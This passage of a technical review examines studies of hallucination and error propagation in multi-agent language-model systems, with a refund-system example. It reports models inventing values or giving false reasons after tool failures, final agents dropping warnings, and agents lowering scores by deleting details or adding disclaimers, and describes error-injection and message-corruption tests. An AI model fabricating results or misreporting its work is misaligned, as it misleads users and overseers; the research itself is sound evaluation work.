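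The judge, Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, scored the explanation that accompanied each answer. For exam questions, it compared claims with the case, the answer options, a human-written explanation and a collection of about 347,000 medical passages. Claims that these sources refuted counted as factual contradictions, and claims that they could neither support nor refute counted as fabrications. The fabrication rate may therefore include true statements that the sources omit. Jang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

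For the two tasks with patient records, the judge counted claims that contradicted the record or each other. It did not count added details that the record neither supported nor contradicted. A finalizer that invents a 30-day refund window adds this kind of detail, so the fabrication rate on exam questions is the most relevant measure for the refund system.

Two of the researchers labelled samples without seeing the judge's labels. On factual claims, they agreed with each other 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 between the two researchers and averaged 0.55 between the judge and each researcher. The judge was therefore about as consistent as a human annotator, but the researchers themselves often disagreed about what counted as a hallucination.

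A multi-agent system beat the single agent on the task in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucination changed by a measurable amount, meaning that the 95% interval excluded zero, in only 12. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. With 36 comparisons, about two would pass this test by chance even if collaboration had no effect. These are the overall hallucination rates for the models at the two extremes:

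| System | GPT-5.4-mini, exam questions | Llama-3.2-3B, exam questions | GPT-5.4-mini, patient notes | Llama-3.2-3B, patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 15.3% | 29.7% | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Panel | 13.1% | 32.6% | 2.2% | 13.9% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 35.1% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Hierarchical | 13.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 14.6% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of system. Averaged over each model's nine comparisons, collaboration changed the rate by −1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, +0.2 for DeepSeek, +1.3 for Qwen and +1.7 for Llama. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made a measurable difference in only one of 12 tests.

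Across the four models, those with higher task scores hallucinated less, with correlations between score and hallucination of −0.82 to −0.97 depending on the task. But when the model stayed the same and only the system changed, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. A developer who divides the work among agents and sees accuracy rise therefore can't infer that the explanations have become more truthful.

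Compared with the single agent, the panel with DeepSeek reduced factual contradictions from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims but increased fabrications from 14.7% to 17.4%. Requiring agreement between agents removes an error only if the agents don't share it, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of how to verify long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times. When the attempts agreed on a value, graders judged it wrong 34% of the time.

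The comparison did not hold computation equal, since the panel needs four model calls, the hierarchical system seven and the single agent one. Extra computation usually helps, so the teams should have had an advantage, which makes it more striking that they did not generally hallucinate less.

### Changing only the model that writes the answer

Jang and colleagues also ran the closest available test of a finalizer. They saved everything the earlier agents in the hierarchical system had written, then reran only the aggregator with different models. These are the shares of claims in the final explanation that were factual contradictions on exam questions:

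| Model behind the earlier agents | GPT-5.4-mini writes the answer | DeepSeek writes it | Qwen writes it | Llama writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the aggregator of Llama's proposals, contradictions fell from 14.8% to 4.4% and fabrications from 17.7% to 10.6%. But GPT-5.4-mini did almost exactly as well working alone, with 4.2% contradictions and 11.0% fabrications, so the improvement is not strong evidence for using the best model as the finalizer. Because the aggregator could read the original case and the answer options, it may have largely ignored the proposals and worked out the answer again. A finalizer that sees only "policy: null" can't do this because it doesn't have the original case.

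The reverse swap is more informative for a strict design. Contradictions appeared in 14.0% of Llama's claims when it worked alone, but in only 3.1% when it wrote from GPT-5.4-mini's proposals. Llama had the question and the case both times, so the proposals must have made the difference. A weak model can evidently write an accurate explanation from accurate text, which suggests that a cheap finalizer may be good enough when the earlier agents are reliable.

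Jang and colleagues conclude that hallucination stays high only when both the proposer and the aggregator are weak. Their results on checking discharge summaries fit this conclusion less well. With Qwen as the aggregator, 9.6% of claims contradicted the patient's record when Qwen also wrote the proposals, and 32.0% did when Llama wrote them. With DeepSeek as the aggregator, the rate was 10.1% with Qwen's proposals and 23.1% with Llama's. Both aggregators had the record but still repeated or built on many of the errors in the proposals. Only GPT-5.4-mini had about the same rate with Llama's proposals (12.5%) as with its own (12.3%). If capable models can be misled even when they have the source, a finalizer without it is unlikely to do better.

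None of the agents in the study used tools, so the aggregator had no failed lookups or missing fields to report. The researchers counted only false or unsupported statements, not omissions.

### Models that can correct themselves

In all three multi-agent systems, a model reads text by copies of itself and decides what to keep. Jang and colleagues therefore suspected that collaboration helped one model and harmed another because the models differed in how well they corrected their own work. To test this, they showed each model the claims that the judge had flagged in the single agent's explanations and asked it to answer again. For factual errors, they also included the passage that refuted the claim or a note that no support existed.

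| Model | Factual contradictions | Fabrications | Contradictions of the patient's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% → 2.0% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 7.3% → 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% → 3.8% | 14.7% → 12.3% | 5.0% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% → 7.2% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% → 12.6% | 15.8% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 20.2% |

All the changes for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek were measurable. For Qwen, only the fall in factual contradictions was measurable, and for Llama, none of the changes were. The models' ranking by average improvement matched their ranking by how much collaboration helped them. With four models, a perfect match has a one in 24 chance of happening by accident, so this result is only suggestive.

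The test also makes correction easier than it is in a team, because the researchers pointed out the errors, while agents in a debate have to find them first. Some of the improvement may not come from feedback. Only explanations with flagged errors got a second attempt, and if errors are partly random, some would have improved on a second attempt even without feedback. A group of second attempts without feedback would have measured this effect.

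The experiment suggests that a reviewer's comments are useful only if the agent receiving them can act on them. For example, a finalizer told that "the policy lookup failed" could change its reply, but one told that "the policy claim is unsupported" could do little except delete the claim.

### A falling score in a chain of agents

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for collaboration. The study ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier agents' outputs, and wrote an improved response. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

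This design is almost the opposite of a strict planner-finalizer system, because the last agent can read everything the others wrote and notice where they disagree.

The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's average score over the whole experiment, 0.272413, matches the average for the last agent in three-agent chains to six decimal places. GPT-5.3's average likewise matches the average for first agents. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 is therefore also the difference between GPT-5.3 and LLaMA, and LLaMA might have scored lower than GPT-5.3 even if it had worked alone.

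A separate test put the three models in all six possible orders:

| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 to 0.271 | 0.769 to 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 to 0.304 | 0.776 to 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 to 0.338 | 0.789 to 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.09 lower when it came last than when it came first, so seeing the other models' responses seems to have lowered its score. The remaining 0.06 or so of the original fall came from having LLaMA write the final response. Accuracy was no lower with GPT-5.3 last than with it first, which suggests that the loss of accuracy in the main experiment came more from the change of model than from the chain.

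It is less clear what a lower score means. The score combines a judge model's estimate with a rule that compares each claim with a list of reference facts. The rule gives a claim the value

r = [(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ)

Here s measures how similar the claim is to the closest reference fact, ψ measures how much it resembles known patterns of hallucination, and λ is the weight given to those patterns. Under the paper's definition, ψ is 0.5 for a claim unrelated to any of the patterns. If λ is 1, such a claim has a value of 0.25 even when it matches a reference fact perfectly. A score of 0.272 therefore does not mean that 27% of the claims were false.

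A false sentence can also be very similar to a true one. The rule could give low scores to both "The refund window is 30 days" and "the refund window is 90 days". A true but unusual detail could get a high score because nothing on the reference list resembles it. An agent could lower the score by deleting such details or by rewriting the response in more standard language. Rewriting can also hide errors. In experiments with inserted errors, some become harder to detect as they pass along a chain of agents.

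Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next. They classified 35.2% of the transitions as corrections and 19.4% as cases where a hallucination became weaker. But 11.4% were deletions, and in another 3.8% an agent distorted or needlessly removed a true claim. This suggests that the agents did correct errors, but that part of the lower score came from making fewer claims.

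The score also depends on how the researchers calculate it. When they removed parts of the scoring method, such as the judge model or the step that splits text into claims, the score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338. They interpret this as evidence that each part helps reduce hallucination, although these parts measure responses rather than generate them. The paper describes calibrating the judge against annotations but gives no figure for how well its scores agree with people's.

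A single model given retrieved documents was more accurate (0.815) than a single agent without documents (0.792) or the chain (0.769), although its hallucination score of 0.352 was higher than the chain's. The accuracy result is a reason to work on the executor's searches before adding agents to revise the answer.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared a single agent with six agents that exchanged answers over five rounds. The hallucination rate was 12.6% for the single agent and 11.8% for the six, which used six times as many tokens. This small difference is hard to interpret because the paper also reports 11.8% as the rate under adversarial conditions, in which the experimenter planted false claims or corrupted the verifier. Without attacks, the six agents had a rate of 0.6%, and the paper gives no corresponding rate for the single agent.

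### Reviewers that add disclaimers

*Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) tested a pipeline on 310 prompts designed to make a model invent things. One was a question about the architecture of the lost Library of Avencord, which supposedly held writings by extraterrestrial visitors. The first agent, based on GPT-3.5, was instructed never to add a disclaimer. Two reviewers based on GPT-4o then rewrote its answer in turn, with instructions to explicitly label speculative or fictional content. The first reviewer also sent the second a note about likely hallucinations.

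Another GPT-4o agent scored the text at each stage on four measures, mostly expressed per 100 words. They were the density of factual-sounding claims (F), references to supposed evidence (G), labels such as "myth" or "fictional" (D), and statements that the scenario isn't real (E). With equal weights, the overall score is

(F + G − D − E) / 12

A lower score is meant to indicate less hallucination. The average fell from 0.001 for the first agent to −0.131 for the last, and the score improved on 302 of the 310 prompts.

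This improvement came entirely from the labels and statements about fiction, which rose by 0.75 and 0.83, and not from removing invented content. The density of factual-sounding claims fell by just 0.015, and references to evidence rose by 0.020. These two changes alone would have made the overall score very slightly worse. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that their measures capture how a text presents its content, not whether the content is correct. They also dropped the original version's headline reductions of up to 2,737%, which came from dividing by a starting score close to zero.

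Labelling invented content can still help users, because readers who know a story is fictional are less likely to be misled. But the label can also be false, as in the final answer about Avencord. That answer begins by attributing the library to legend, when the library came from a prompt written to induce fabrication. It then describes the building and the discoveries that scholars reportedly made there. Counting atomic claims would probably reveal many unsupported ones, including the claim that the legend exists.

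The experiment also has no single-agent control. The reviewers differed from the first agent in their model and instructions, as well as in having an earlier draft. A fair test would give one GPT-4o agent the same prompts, the instruction to add disclaimers, and as many tokens as the whole pipeline used. That agent might add just as many disclaimers. It might also say that it has no record of such a library, which no agent in the pipeline was told to do.

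Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, removed one of these differences by using Llama 3.1 for every agent. The instructions still differed, and the first agent also had settings that made its output more random. Of the 310 prompts, 217 were realistic questions about uncertain subjects and 93 encouraged fabrication. The averages for three of the measures were:

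| Agent | Factual-sounding claims | Disclaimers | Explicit context |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.477 | 0.135 | 0.348 |
| First reviewer | 0.436 | 0.208 | 0.510 |
| Final reviewer | 0.488 | 0.184 | 0.551 |

The reported overall improvement from the first agent to the last was 31% to 36%, depending on the weights. These figures count references to supposed evidence as a good sign, but the researchers reversed this choice when they later revised the other study. The published averages still show an improvement under the revised rule, although the final text contained slightly more factual-sounding claims than the unreviewed text.

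The last step is the most relevant to a finalizer. The final reviewer had instructions to return clean text for the user, without notes or internal reasoning. It removed some of the disclaimers that the first reviewer added, and the density of factual-sounding claims rose again. A finalizer could also remove a warning such as "policy lookup failed" when it turns a cautiously worded state into fluent prose.

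### Whether dividing roles reduces hallucination

These measurements do not support the general claim that dividing roles reduces hallucination. Jang and colleagues provide the best evidence because they kept the model the same within each comparison and checked their judge against human judgments. They found a modest reduction for one model and no change or an increase for the others. The more favourable studies changed the model or its instructions along with the number of agents, and relied on scores that can improve when a text contains fewer details or more disclaimers. Similarly, dividing the roles in the α-UMi experiments reduced invented API names only when combined with a particular kind of training.

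Most of the studies also divide the work differently from a strict planner-finalizer system. Their extra agents reread a question or draft that the final agent can also see. A strict system instead withholds material from the final agent, and the effect may depend on which material it withholds. In *MARCH* (2026), a checker reads the source documents but not the answer it is checking, so that the answer can't bias it. A strict finalizer, by contrast, sees another agent's account of the evidence but not the evidence itself.

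To measure the effect of that arrangement, a developer would need to check the finalizer's claims against both the consolidated state and the full trajectory. Claims that don't match the state are the finalizer's own errors. Claims that match the state but not the trajectory are errors from an earlier agent, usually the summarizer. The developer would also need to count omissions.

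## Experiments that insert a wrong value early in the chain

Researchers can seldom tell from a wrong answer which agent introduced the error. In an error-injection experiment, they insert the error themselves, so they know what it is and where it entered. They let one agent finish, change a value in its output, and let the later agents continue. In the refund system, a program could change the executor's "240 dollars" to "310 dollars" before the summarizer reads it, then search the reply to the customer for "310".

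Some runs would go wrong anyway, so a good experiment also runs each task unaltered. The effect of the error is then

P(wrong answer | error inserted) − P(wrong answer | nothing inserted)

### One figure through four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain that resembles the strict architecture. A researcher agent extracts figures from companies' financial filings. An analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the researcher reads only the previous agent's text, whereas every agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' cascades kept the original prompt.

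The test used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with exact numerical answers about real filings. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar call the altered figures hallucinations, although no model invented them.

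In one illustration, the altered text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as 71.2 billion dollars instead of the correct 63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% on the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no access to the filing, approves the report as sound.

A rise of 8.3% to 71.2 billion implies costs of about 65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure of 63.1 billion would have shown a fall of about 4%. The error turned this fall into a rise, which was then given a false explanation. Correcting 71.2 to 63.1 in the final report would leave the false percentage and explanation in place.

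Singh and Pawar used two methods to look for the altered figures at every stage. A GPT-4o judge, told to act as a financial auditor, flagged suspicious claims without seeing any source. A number checker written in ordinary code compared the text with the correct answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's unaltered output.

| Text examined | GPT-4o judge | Number checker | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
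| Researcher's, after alteration | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Neither method found 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7%) in the final text. Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving undetected, but some were probably no longer in the text, because a short report leaves figures out. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92.2% of the altered numbers were still in the analyst's text but only 65.9% were in the writer's. The fall in detection therefore includes both errors that became harder to recognise and errors that were left out. The two experiments used different models, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributed.

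The count of surviving numbers can also be too low. A search for the altered number would miss a report that omits the 71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise, even though that report would still mislead its reader.

Better judges caught more of the altered figures in the researcher's text, with Llama 3 70B finding 51.4% and Qwen3.5-397B finding 87.0%. Qwen found 98.0% of the altered percentages but only 85.6% of the altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can plausibly differ by 15% or more. Singh and Pawar do not report how often these judges flagged correct figures, and a judge can raise its detection rate by flagging more figures overall.

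### Checks at every handoff

The experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash compared three versions of the chain: one with no checks, one with a number checker after the last agent, and one with a checker, or "gate", at each of the three handoffs. Each gate marked wrong values and instructed the next agent to use the correct ones.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
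| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the final check ran after the last agent and no agent received its findings, so it could not change anything. The small difference between the first two columns must therefore come from variation between runs. The third version differed from the second both in when it checked and in whether it could correct errors.

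A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back for correction or withhold it. The number checker found 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text of the first experiment, so such a check would have had many errors to act on. Early checks may still be better, because they can stop the analyst from calculating anything from a wrong figure, but the study does not establish how large that advantage is.

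The gates also relied on reference values, which a developer would not have for a new question. But the harness usually holds the raw tool results. In the refund system, ordinary code could compare "amount: 240" in the consolidated state with the value the database returned before the finalizer runs. This would catch a summarizer's copying error but not an out-of-date database or a lookup of the wrong order, because in both of those cases the state would match the record.

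The gates caught 266 altered figures, but in 87 of these cases the wrong value was removed and the correct one was not restored. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these missing figures. But the score differed more between the two versions without working corrections (0.28) than between no check and checks at every handoff (0.23). The scoring model also had no access to the correct figures, so its scores could not measure accuracy.

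### Why the escape rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive a chain. They treat the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of passing the next stage depends only on the error's current form. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the chances of escaping each gate, then

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This multiplication is valid only if s₂ is the escape rate among errors that escaped the first gate, and s₃ is the rate among errors that escaped the first two. But the reported rates are shares of all 346 figures. The first gate caught 75.4% of them, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Multiplying the corresponding escape rates would imply that the three gates together caught 89.4%, but they actually caught 76.9%.

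The first gate caught 261 figures, and all three together caught 266. The later gates caught only 5 of the 85 figures that the first gate missed, so 94% of those 85 passed all three. The second gate caught 179 figures, at least 174 of which the first gate had already flagged. When one gate missed a figure, perhaps because of an unusual format, later checks of the same kind usually missed it too. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between the predicted 10.6% and the measured 16.2% to formatting and rounding, but the formula would be wrong even without those problems.

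The last rate, 89.3%, overstates how hard the errors were to detect by the end, because earlier corrections had removed most of the altered figures before the third gate ran. The altered figure was still present in 70.2% of cases after the analyst and 24.6% after the writer. If the gates caught only figures still in the text, the second caught about 74% of those remaining and the third about 44%.

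These numbers also weaken the advice to put the most resources into the first gate. It flagged three quarters of the figures, yet most of the altered numbers were still in the analyst's text afterwards. The largest drop came after the second gate. The analyst may have repeated wrong values next to their corrections, or ignored the corrections until a second warning. Running the chain with only the first gate would have isolated its effect.

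The study shows that a wrong figure often passes through three more agents and reaches the reader. Repeatedly checking figures against a reliable record, and passing on the corrections, can remove most of the wrong ones. The study also gives a good reason to check figures before an agent calculates with them, but it provides no usable formula for longer chains.

### Single agents pass on errors too

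Singh and Pawar had no single-agent version of their pipeline, so they could not test whether the handoffs caused the errors that survived. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, inserted errors into the work of single agents that could see their whole record. A program changed one argument in the agent's first tool call before the call ran. For example, it changed London to Manchester, so the agent received a genuine result for the wrong city.

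Across 1,085 pairs of clean and altered runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and no call failed for other reasons, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents got 516 tasks right in the clean run but failed 286 of them in the altered run. In 157 of these failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. An agent with access to the full trajectory can notice an error, but these agents often did not. Most of the models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the prompts did not describe the tools' parameters, so current agents may recover more often.

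The estimated effect depended heavily on how it was measured. Gurram found an effect of 22 points using code that compared the agent's actions and answer with the simulated tools' correct results. When three language models judged the same pairs, the estimate was 2.5 points. The judges saw only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they could not tell whether a temperature was right. On a text-matching measure, answers scored slightly higher with the errors than without them.

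Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to resist the inserted errors because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to alter. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the inserted error. Without the clean runs for comparison, this could have been mistaken for robustness.

### A second route for the evidence

An agent is more likely to reject a wrong value if it has a correct one to compare it with. In the trip-planning experiment that Rodrigues relabelled, the two agents that read the misinformed agent's messages had the correct destination. Under the new labels, 49 of their 50 outputs attributed the wrong city to another agent or source, and none asserted that it was the destination. Singh and Pawar's answer writer had no second source, so it could not report a conflict.

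Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026) directly tested the value of a second route. In their sequential design, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent. The "flat" design has the same agents but also sends the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent. In a third design, a single supervisor receives the worker's evidence. Zhou and colleagues altered, delayed, shortened or removed messages while the agents worked on 100 tasks, including online shopping and fixing software.

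Across all faults, the flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential design 3.3% and the supervisor design 3.2%. When the fault corrupted the evidence after the worker had sent it, the extra route raised the success rate by about 42 percentage points. When the worker's own input was wrong or missing, the extra route made almost no difference, because both routes carried the same faulty evidence.

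On some tasks, a run succeeded only if the expected evidence also reached the decision agent. One run failed with a correct answer because three evidence fields were missing. The success rates therefore show how well each design preserved the evidence for an answer, and understate how often the answer was right.

Switching to the flat design rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. But a second route does not guarantee that the agent will use the correct copy. In the flat design, corrupted evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs and 3.1% of software runs to fail.

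In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues added a check that could request the evidence again. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and then with this and other protections:

| What the fault corrupted | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| The first evidence message | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| That message and any repeats | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

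In the refund system, a new database lookup could therefore help where resending the state could not.

Designs with the same name can differ in whether they have such a route. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also introduced mistakes into agents' messages and found that a hierarchical design lost the least performance, 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In that hierarchy, one agent directed two others that could talk to each other. In Zhou and colleagues' "hierarchical" design, the supervisor depended on one worker's message, and the design did no better than a chain.

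### Lost information and blind trust

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of faults, applying 15 types to three existing systems by changing prompts, agents' outputs and message routes. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of roles, Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back, and Camel shops online through a dialogue between two agents. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one.

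Critical information loss removes information that an agent needs for its reasoning. Camel scored about 67% under this fault, and MetaGPT scored above 90%. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared message pool, where later agents can look up what the last message left out. That explanation fits Zhou and colleagues' results, but the two systems also had different tasks. A programming problem usually states its requirements in the original prompt, so a lost message may matter less than it does in a shopping dialogue.

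The blind-trust fault has two parts. In Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to trust the answer generator unconditionally, then inserted errors into the generator's reasoning. MetaGPT's score under blind trust fell to zero. In Table-Critic, the stronger model did much worse than the weaker one:

| System and fault | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Table-Critic, blind trust | 6.3% | 70.6% |
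| Table-Critic, confused roles | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| MetaGPT, hallucinated content | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| MetaGPT, unworkable plan | 55.9% | 43.8% |

GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction to trust the generator and accepted its errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged them. In MetaGPT, where agents could compare a message with the original task, GPT-5 recovered more often than DeepSeek-V3. The stronger model therefore did better when recovery required reasoning about the evidence, but worse when it required disobeying an instruction. The comparison involves only two models, both now well behind the best available, so it does not establish that blind trust grows with capability.

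A finalizer can be in a similar position even when nobody has deliberately inserted an error. Developers may tell it to use only the facts in the consolidated state, so that it doesn't invent others. If it follows this instruction exactly, it will also repeat any wrong amount in the state. Removing the instruction would make fabrication more likely, so it is safer to have code compare the state with the tool results, or to let the finalizer report a conflict when the state disagrees with the user's question.

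### Predicting how far an error travels

Injecting an error at every point in a large system takes a lot of computation. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces REPA ("response-aware error propagation among agents"), a model intended to predict the effects of such errors from measurements of the individual agents.

REPA compares a normal run of a question with an altered run. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two, from 0 to 1, on four scales: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. For each agent v, REPA then fits two tables of coefficients:

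x_in(v) = A(v) f(v)

x_out(v) = M(v) x_in(v)

Here f(v) collects the inserted change and the changes in the messages that the agent receives. A(v) describes how these alter the agent's input, and M(v) how the altered input changes its output. An agent that tends to correct errors has small coefficients in M(v), while one that repeats them has large ones. To predict the effect on the whole system, REPA multiplies the coefficients along each route through the workflow and adds up the routes:

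ŷ = C T B z

Here z is the inserted change, B describes where it enters, T describes how the agents pass it on, and C selects the output the researchers examine.

Suppose, as an invented example with all errors measured on one scale, that the summarizer passes on half of any change in its input and the finalizer passes on 80%. An error of size 1 in the executor's report changes the reply by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The same error inserted after the summarizer changes the reply by 0.8. If the researchers score the consolidated state instead of the reply, the first error has an effect of 0.5 and the second has none, because it entered after the summarizer wrote that state. A single robustness figure for a system therefore means little unless readers know where the researchers inserted the error and which output they scored.

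Yu and colleagues fitted the REPA model to six workflows, including chains, debates and voting, using three open-weight Qwen models. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the final change across experimental conditions, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three Qwen models. A simpler regression that predicted the final change directly from the inserted one averaged 0.47. REPA's size estimates were only slightly more accurate than the regression's, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26.

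They also tested the model in ten task settings: three sets of questions that need several facts and seven subjects such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. The correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. On photosynthesis, REPA ordered the conditions well (0.82) but misjudged the size of the change by 0.39 on average. Its results are more useful for deciding where to test first than for estimating how many users would receive a wrong answer.

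One weakness of the measurements is that the model scoring the changes also received information about the intended error, though it was instructed not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a different scoring procedure against stronger models, but they acknowledge that this does not validate the earlier scores. The scores also measure how much the content changed, not whether the answer became wrong.

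The accuracy results do not depend on those scores. When the same factual error reached every agent that read the shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. When it reached only one agent, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The largest model had the highest accuracy on unaltered questions but lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents read the error. In a strict planner-finalizer system, an error in the consolidated state reaches only one agent, but that agent writes the answer and has no other source for the facts, so the smaller loss may not apply.

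REPA can also help in choosing which agent to support. Giving retrieved documents to one agent chosen using REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over giving none, and used 16% more tokens. For two of the three models, this worked about as well as giving the documents to every agent, and used little more than half as many tokens.

### How often such errors arise

Injection experiments measure transmission, which is the chance that an error reaches the answer once it exists. The number of wrong answers that users receive also depends on how often agents make such errors:

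P(early error reaches the answer) = P(early error) × P(it reaches the answer | early error)

If 60% of errors reached the answer, a summarizer that miscopied a figure in 1% of runs would spoil 0.6% of answers, and one that did so in 20% of runs would spoil 12%. The error rate can vary far more than the share of errors that reach the answer. In Barrak's structured chains, the first agent's error rate ranged from 0.8% to 40.5%, depending on the model and the task.

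Natural errors may also spread differently from inserted ones. Singh and Pawar's program altered figures at random, regardless of how hard the question was. Real errors are likely to be more common on hard questions, where later agents are also more likely to fail. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes. An inserted figure can conflict with the rest of the text, which makes it easier to notice than an error that a model reached through its own reasoning.

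In natural failures, errors can take several steps to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. But many errors begin with the orchestrator. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in the final reports of three research systems and attributed 84.7%, 52.6% and 100% of them to the orchestrator. In two of the systems, most were citation errors. Altering a figure in a subordinate agent's output would not reproduce mistakes that the orchestrator makes itself.

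## Experiments in which tools return missing or partial results

When a failed tool returns nothing, or only part of what an agent asked for, the agent that writes the answer has to notice the gap and tell the user. Several studies from 2026 count honest reports of such gaps separately from invented answers, which ReWOO's early tool-failure test did not do. Agents usually report a failure honestly when it is signalled, meaning that the tool returns an error such as a timeout. They often miss unsignalled failures, in which the tool returns a success status with empty, damaged or partial data.

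### Success statuses without usable data

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items in 16 fictional settings such as banking, inventory and flights. Each item asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply. The model has to call the tool, which returns the same unusable result however often the model calls it, so the only honest answer is that the lookup failed. The main tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the responses into four labels. Suppose the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns a success status with the value "#Zx!!":

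| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the balance and blames the tool's result | "The account service returned an unreadable value" |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the balance and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances" |
| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" |
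| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" |

Sethi and colleagues call a response dishonest if it is a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. They based the main results on 688 items. In the other 336, the question went beyond the tool's description, so a refusal that cited the tool's limits could be true.

The model's instructions resembled those of a deployed product and told it to base its answer on the value from the tool. Under this prompt, 97 of the 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

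| Status | Content | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Server error | 0% |
| Error | Timeout | 0% |
| Success | Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Success | No data | 8.1% |
| Success | Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Success | Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success | Unreadable value | 23.3% |
| Success | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

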